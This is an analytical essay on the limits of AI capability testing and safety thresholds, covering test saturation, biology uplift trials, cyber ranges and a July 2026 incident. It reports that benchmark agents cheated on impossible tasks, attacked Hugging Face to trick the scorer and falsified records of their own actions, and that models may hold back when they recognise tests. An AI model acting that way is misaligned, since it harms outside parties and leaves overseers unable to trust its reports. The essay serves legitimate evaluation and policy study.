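Weak elicitation is one reason detection might fall so low. Testers may give a model too little time or leave out tools a real attacker would have. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Repeating the test helps only if another test could detect a danger the last one missed. Clean results from two independent tests, each with a 60% chance of detecting danger, would reduce the chance of danger to about 7%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next, so ten clean results may provide little more evidence than one.

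The answer also depends on the starting estimate, and companies have no long record on which to base one. An adviser who started at 60% would still estimate 39% after the better test, while one who started at 5% would estimate about 2%. Two officials can therefore read the same result correctly and still disagree about a model's safety.

A positive result is far more informative. Even one from the test with 20% detection would raise the advisers' estimate from 30% to 63%.

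### When the tests ran out

To rule out an ability, testers need tasks that a model can't do without it. By early 2026 Anthropic was running short of such tasks for one of its most important thresholds, the automation of AI research, because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of how well a model works by itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic concluded that it could not.

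A survey is reasonable because people who work with a model every day notice faults that no benchmark covers. But this one included only 16 people. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer.

METR's May review criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low if it had only had the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any report that the model had automated a key field.

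METR also found a gap in the argument's logic. Anthropic had considered whether AI could automate research completely, but had overlooked that AI might speed up research a great deal before then.

Before its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had described Claude Mythos 5 as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and on the expected trend, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. In the August report, the company updated its threshold for automated research and again rated the risk from it as "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

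In November METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger, and faster research does no great harm until it produces something dangerous that people fail to control. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from METR's Ajeya Cotra, that AI seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

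The delay is more worrying than the disagreement. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, and even then its answer was only "plausible". A warning that takes this long to interpret leaves little time to respond, especially at a company improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Testers have had to look for other kinds of evidence. The nonprofit METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access, including an open-ended research task. This evidence is much better than a survey of 16 people, but outsiders now have to trust the company for most of it.

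Harder tests would reduce that dependence, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the models might master the tasks before the testers finished.

### Biology scores and laboratory work

In biology, test scores suggested more danger than a realistic trial then found. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) posed difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly. An official who saw those figures could reasonably have feared that a beginner with a chatbot could soon do an expert's work.

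*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the study, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, and a randomly chosen group could use AI models. Only 5.2% of that group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance.

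These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The range around that estimate ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled it.

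The benchmark score may have accurately measured what the model knew, but it was a poor proxy for what a novice could do with the model. A novice has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and then do delicate work by hand, and a question-and-answer test measures none of these skills.

The trial also offers only limited reassurance. It tested beginners, so it offers little guidance on how much AI would help a trained biologist. The models it used date from mid-2025 and are several generations old, so an official who cited it today as proof that AI is safe would be relying on an outdated measurement.

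OpenAI had to act before anyone had this evidence. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer, as a high biological risk. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, AISI found seven universal attacks on the model's safeguards, all of which OpenAI then patched. The trial suggests that novices posed less danger than people feared, but that does not make OpenAI's earlier precaution a mistake.

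Risk can also turn out higher than a company thought even though the model's ability has not changed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, without the company noticing. Most of these exchanges were presumably harmless, but Anthropic then raised its February estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low". Even an excellent biology benchmark would not have revealed that the filters were off.

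### From a weak network to a hardened one

In hacking, the tests led people to expect too little. AISI's cyber ranges became much harder between April and December 2026, and the results still improved:

| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Stronger security controls |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Best result | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |
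| Other results | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-6 Astra, all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten in April, but even its failed attempts made substantial progress. AISI reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so a reader who looked only at the failure rate would have missed how close it was to finishing.

Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

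AISI's two trend projections for hacking tasks were also too slow. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 can exaggerate how suddenly the models improved. Suppose an attack succeeds only if all 20 of its steps work. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete about 4% of its attacks. If it improves to 98% per step, it will complete about 67%. An official who tracks only completed attacks will see almost no successes for a long time, followed by a sudden rise.

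Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, shows a large but less dramatic gain. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human labels of difficulty may not reliably predict which challenges are difficult for AI.

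One accurate briefing could therefore report that GPT-6 Astra beat Britain's hardest cyber range every time it finished a run, and another that it failed every elite challenge. An official needs both results to judge the model's ability, and additional information to judge the risk.

Conditions on the range favoured the attacker, since the models had a head start, their safeguards were off and there was no security team to evade. A team that watched its network around the clock would have had more than five hours to notice even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack, but a small firm that reads its alerts the next morning would not have noticed it in time. The result is therefore more alarming for some defenders than for others, and a single score can't show which defenders are more at risk.

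AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The models attacked a hardened target without human help, which fits one part of OpenAI's definition well. The results are weaker evidence that the models meet the other part, which refers to many real critical systems.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A capability test normally measures what a model can do when asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during such a test, although nobody had asked them to.

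METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could communicate. The 1,200 or so agents that Painter described to the Senate went on to share more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

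The benchmark's score would have shown very little of this. An agent given an impossible task gets a zero whether it gives up honestly or attacks another company. The benchmark also scores each agent separately, but these agents organised projects that none of them could have completed alone. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Others risked their own scores on experiments so that the group could learn from the results.

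Ability doesn't explain why the agents joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their assigned task and took part anyway, while at least one judged it malicious and refused. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem for anyone who checks a score by reading the transcripts.

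The number of agents also matters. Suppose one agent in a thousand would start something like this. Testers who watch 100 agents would have about a 90% chance of seeing none that do, while a company that runs 10,000 would almost certainly have at least one. In July, a single agent's message board attracted hundreds of other agents.

The experiment used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI considered highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but that failure would have been poor evidence that OpenAI could safely run an experiment like this one.

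METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its main conclusions.

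Testers can measure tendencies as well as abilities. In September AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tampers with software that other people rely on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI has stated that GPT-6 Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so AISI's result is separate evidence. Just as the American war plan left out fire, a briefing about capability scores would leave out this kind of figure.

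A model may behave differently outside a simulation, and a low rate of bad behaviour could just mean that the model recognised the test. Measuring tendencies therefore has the same problem with negative results as measuring abilities.

### Whether commitment beats discretion

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this and still prefer them to case-by-case decisions. A company is under the most pressure to release a model just after finishing it, when it has already spent the money and rivals are close behind. If it has promised in advance what it will do, it will find it harder to talk itself into a release.

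Anthropic's July models provide some support for this argument. METR could judge whether the models had crossed a threshold because Anthropic had written one down. If the company had promised only to act responsibly, it would have been much harder to show that any obligation depended on whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.

Companies write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A revision can be an improvement. In May, METR had complained that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility of AI speeding up research without fully automating it, and a threshold based on acceleration deals with that complaint. Outsiders could apply the old and new wording to the same models to check whether a change has loosened the threshold.

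Thresholds also differ a good deal between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it hard for outsiders to compare companies or verify that a model has crossed a threshold, and could lead to a race to the bottom. For cyber and biological misuse, it proposes common thresholds based on expected harm, taking into account how a company releases its model. In the hospital example, this would mean stricter treatment for the weaker model with public weights. That seems right, but someone would still have to estimate the number of attackers and the strength of the defences, and those estimates are open to the same pressures as a capability score.

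A threshold limits discretion only if a test result can settle whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, it was using what Meehl would have called clinical judgement, even though its policy looked like a formula.

Companies could deal with this by deciding in advance what they will do when a test saturates. For example, they could promise to treat a model as over the threshold whenever their tests can no longer rule that out. That rule would have required extra safeguards for Opus 4.6, which METR agreed was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and also for the July models, which may really have crossed the early-warning line.

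Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on what it requires. Better protection against theft might still be reasonable after several false alarms, but a ban on release would be much harder to justify on the same evidence. Without some rule of this kind, a company's commitment weakens as its models improve, because each saturated test leaves another decision to the company's judgement.
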